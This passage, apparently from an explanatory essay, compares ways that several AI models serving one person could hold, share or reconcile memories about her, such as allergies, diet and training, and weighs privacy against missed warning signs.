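
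If Mara held the store herself, no company could keep her as a customer by refusing to release her profile. Wang and colleagues expect holding one's own store to become easier as capable models run on people's own devices. Companies could still press her to give them access, for example by giving worse service to people who share less. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over a "consent or pay" model that got around limits on combining personal data.

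Errors could still spread if Mara held the store herself. Three assistants can read a false "no allergies" from her phone as easily as from a company's server. The error might last longer on her phone, because a company can look for suspicious patterns across thousands of profiles and Mara has only her own. Either she or a company could limit the spread by keeping each assistant's entries separate.

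### Sharing a few facts and reconciling when necessary

A middle course is to share a few declared facts, leave inferences with the assistant that made them, and reconcile profiles only when two assistants have to act together. Lum and Zhang's system is a simple way to enforce the first two parts. It labels memories private or shared and treats unlabeled ones as private. The underlying software applies this rule, so the agents don't have to remember it. In 450 trials where every memory was private, no memory reached another agent. But the labels only control which agents can see a memory, so a false shared fact would still reach all of them.

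| What Mara's assistants hold | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| nut allergy, which she declared | every assistant that arranges food receives it |
| birthday, 3 May in one profile and 5 May in another | sharing reveals the conflict, and Mara settles it |
| worry about her heart, which she declared | stays with the coach, because she hasn't chosen to share it |
| knee injury, which she declared | the work assistant receives only "no long run on Saturdays" |
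| "vegetarian", an inference | stays with the work and booking assistants |
| "eats chicken and fish", from logged meals | stays with the coach |
| accepts late dinners, but needs early nights for training | the assistants reconcile these when a booking would run late |

The heart and knee examples show that "declared" can't be the only test, and that Mara still has to choose what to share. The assistants don't need one general answer about her diet. The booking assistant can keep suggesting vegetarian restaurants for team dinners while the coach suggests chicken at home. When both can change Friday's reservation, they compare their information about her diet, find the conflict, and ask her who is coming. They save her answer for that dinner only, which also stops them from undoing each other's bookings. This works only if both can see the reservation, because otherwise neither can detect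 the conflict.

The middle course loses some of the gains that Wang and colleagues measured, because much of the useful evidence was in searches and purchases that nobody had declared as preferences. Mara could recover some of those gains by letting one assistant read another's records for a single task, such as finding her a new hobby.

Separate profiles work badly when warning signs are spread across several assistants. Suppose Mara is eating too little for the amount she trains. The work assistant sees that she has stopped ordering lunch, the booking assistant sees cancelled dinners, and the coach sees her running more slowly. The assistants never compare what they have seen, because Mara hasn't told any of them about the problem and none of their tasks require them to work together.

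Weak signs add up, as the clues about the heart specialist did. Suppose 2% of people like Mara are eating too little, and each sign is five times as likely in them as in people who are eating enough (both figures are invented). One sign then raises the chance that she is eating too little to 9%, and three independent signs raise it to 72%. With a common profile, an assistant could notice the pattern and ask whether she is all right. But the assistant her employer provides could notice it too. More than a quarter of the people with all three signs would also be eating enough. If the profiles were separate, Mara could ask the coach to check the other two for such signs, but she would have to think of asking before she needed the help.
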